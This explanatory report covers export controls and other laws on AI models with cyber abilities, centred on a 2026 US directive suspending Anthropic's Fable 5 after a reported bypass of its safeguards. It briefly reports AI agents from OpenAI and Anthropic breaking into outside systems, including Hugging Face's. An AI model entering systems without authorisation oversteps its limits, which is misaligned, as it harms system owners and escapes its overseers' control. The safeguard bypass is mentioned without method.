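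Releasing a model's weights is permanent, so it should require stronger evidence than admitting a few more users to a hosted model. The developer has to consider both what the model can do at release and what it could do after other people alter it and give it better tools. Waiting makes most sense when defenders are using the time to fix flaws and no comparable open-weight model exists. If one already exists, withholding another adds little protection and denies defenders a tool that may suit them better.

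## What can governments require or forbid?

AI developers make most decisions about access, but governments can overrule them. A law can restrict a model, the people who use it or the tools it calls. It can also punish an act, such as breaking into a computer, whatever software the offender used. Rules about models and tools can prevent harm, but they do little about copies that people already have. Criminal law still applies to people who use those copies, though usually only after the damage is done.

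Governments have tried twice before to control security software through export rules, which require a licence to send certain goods or knowledge abroad.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Until the end of 1996, the US government treated most strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country. Companies could fairly easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher recovered a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in about eight days by trying possible keys on some 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

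Export controls didn't keep strong encryption inside the US. Phil Zimmermann's free email encryption program, PGP, came out in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. The rules covered software but not printed books, so PGP's supporters published its code as a book, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer. Programmers in other countries also wrote their own encryption software.

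US companies complained that they were losing sales to these foreign products, and online shopping needed better protection than 40-bit keys. In 1999 a federal appeals panel also held that the licensing rules violated free speech, in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. It also let people publish source code online if they notified the authorities.

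The export controls probably delayed strong encryption in mass-market products, which may have helped intelligence agencies for some years. They also did lasting damage, because many browsers and websites kept supporting the weak encryption designed for export. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick them into using it.

### Intrusion software in 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. The lists take legal effect only through each state's own laws. In December 2013 the members added systems for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. Intrusion software evades or defeats a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. The members mainly wanted to limit sales of commercial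 spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

Security researchers objected that the definition depended on how software works rather than what it is for. An exploit written for a penetration test works the same way as one written for a spy. The US Commerce Department received more than 260 comments when it proposed its own version in May 2015. Companies warned that an engineer might need a licence to explain a flaw to a foreign colleague, or to report it to a foreign manufacturer. HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal complexity.

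The US didn't adopt that proposal and went back to negotiate. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted knowledge shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The US rule that took effect in March 2022 allows most exports of these tools without a licence, unless the exporter knows that someone will use them on a system without its owner's permission.

The spyware trade continued, partly because a licensing system lets a government approve sales as well as block them. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and withdrew it only in 2016, the year after a leak exposed its customers. Israel, which isn't a member but applies similar controls, approved exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware.

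### The Claude Fable 5 directive

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against a hosted AI model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted partners. On 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a licence to export either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That included foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models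 available.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

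#### How serious was the bypass?

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Both sides agree that the bypass worked but disagree about how dangerous it was.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks compared the result of the bypass to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed it.

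Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating an exploit, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that more than 100 security researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering defensive work.

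Anthropic's own tests are the most detailed public evidence, but the company had a great deal of money at stake. If the results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers, who could have used other models. The government might answer that a small bypass can lead to a larger one. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

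Some critics also suspected a political motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an existing feud in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Others thought Anthropic had provoked the directive by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. One of them, the security researcher Peter Girnus, still pointed out that export limits on software, including those on encryption, have generally failed.

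#### The conditions for lifting the controls

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in a letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report for Reuters that he reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

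Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised designated government agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and offered staff and computing power for joint research.

The government therefore gained continuing influence over a developer without passing a law. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, similarly complained that the government was making policy through private letters to single companies.

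#### Is using a model an export?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 12 June relied on two legal provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

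The second provision is an awkward basis for a ban that covered every foreigner in the world. A more basic problem is that using a model remotely may not count as an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US counts as exporting it to their home country. But a Canadian in Boston who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

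A foreign company could ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against treating access as a release of technology on that basis. Its reason is that export law doesn't treat giving a foreigner in the US a finished program as a release of technology, even though experts can sometimes work out the program's source code. Rozenshtein suggests that answers useful for building cyber weapons might themselves be controlled technology, but the letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers.

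Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework is at least plausible, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it novel and uncertain. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls a week later, which gave the company most of what it wanted.

In November BIS issued a general rule on remote access, but it covers chips and servers, not models. Since 19 November, data centres using the controlled chips have needed a licence to provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule doesn't stop anyone in China from using a hosted model, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads it as claiming more authority than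 BIS had before. If courts accept that claim, a future directive like the one against Fable 5 would be easier to defend.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the Fable 5 directive, President Trump signed an order that relies on cooperation. Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA director uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for those models. A participating developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and works with the government to choose those partners. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

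The order states that this part doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. Developers can refuse to take part, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers refuse or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

The framework is less voluntary than it looks, because the Commerce Department can still use export law. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools" it can use if they don't follow the order's process. In late June, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and gave the government their names. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't quite the best process.

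Other parts of the order address the shortage of people to check and fix flaws. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate their searches for vulnerabilities, confirm what they find and decide which patches matter most. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, and that a central store of information about vulnerabilities could attract attackers.

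### What each instrument reaches

The table compares these measures with the other main ones in the US and EU.

| Instrument | What it reaches | Binding? | Who enforces it | Does it cover open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Models, tools and knowledge sent to foreigners | Yes | Commerce Department | Probably not after publication |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models with strong cyber abilities | On agencies, not on developers | The agencies it names | Only if the developer volunteers before release |
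| Computer-misuse law | Acts | Yes | Police and prosecutors | Yes, whichever model the offender used |
| EU AI Act | Models offered in the EU | Yes | European Commission | Yes, with full duties for the most capable |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Software and connected devices | Yes | National authorities | Mainly through products that contain them |
| California and New York laws | Developers of the largest models | Yes (New York's from January 2027) | State authorities | Yes |
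| White House accord | Six companies | No | Nobody | Only those the six companies release |
| Government review of applicants | Users of restricted models | A condition of access, not a law | The developer and the US government | No |

### Computer-misuse law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Authorisation depends on the owner's permission, not the technique used, and a working password doesn't amount to permission.

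The test is less helpful when someone misuses access they already have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a number-plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that this didn't break the law because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a bad purpose. An employee who tells an agent to copy customer records that the employee is already allowed to view might not break this law either, though other laws could apply.

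Intent is a bigger obstacle with agents. The attackers who directed GTG-1002's campaign plainly meant to break in. It would be much harder to show that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) argues that the intrusion would have been a felony if a person had done it. But prosecutors can't charge an agent, so there may be no one to charge with a crime that requires intent. A victim could still sue the developer for negligence, which doesn't require it. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the incident, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

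Executive Order 14409 creates no new offence, but it directs the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI, including the use of agents to obtain data unlawfully. Justice Department policy since 2022 has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, though a policy is easier to change than a law.

Some countries' laws also cover tools. In the UK, it is an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. That belief is hard to prove when the program is a dual-use scanner, and easier to prove when it is a model that the supplier has altered and sold to criminals.

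### The EU's rules

The EU AI Act, unlike the US order, imposes binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice that accompanies the law lists cyberattacks among the risks developers should assess.

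The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Within the EU, such an order could have a similar effect to the Fable 5 directive, but published law sets out the grounds and the procedure for it.

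EU law exempts developers of open-weight models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. A Chinese developer that offers such a model in the EU has the same main duties as Anthropic. A recall would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The law generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover accidents with models that developers never release, such as one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face accident.

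The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the software that agents attack. Since September 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product have had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This duty doesn't cover flaws that an agent finds but nobody is exploiting. The authorities therefore don't collect a long list of unpatched flaws, but they also can't tell from these reports how many findings are waiting for a fix.

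### State laws and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest companies must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors, though the law doesn't require an independent audit. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reports.

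The California law mentions cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents fell far short of that threshold.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Nobody can enforce these promises in court, but an auditor might still find problems such as the missing network boundary in Anthropic's tests, if the company gives it enough access.

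### Choosing who gets access

The US government also influences which users get restricted models. It approved the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and it reviews every application for Anthropic's highest access tier. This vetting is more precise than a ban by nationality, which would exclude trustworthy foreign testers of power grids and admit criminals who are US citizens. But it leaves foreign organisations dependent on the US government, and Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the Fable 5 shutdown a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI.

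The US government could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on Anthropic's computers. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released about two months after the controls ended, is harder to control because people can download it and run it on their own computers, as they could with PGP. Governments can still forbid companies to host it and prosecute people who use it for crimes. Thomas and colleagues quote Isaac Harris of the non-profit Frontier Security Institute as saying in June that it was still unclear how the US would handle equally dangerous models from China.
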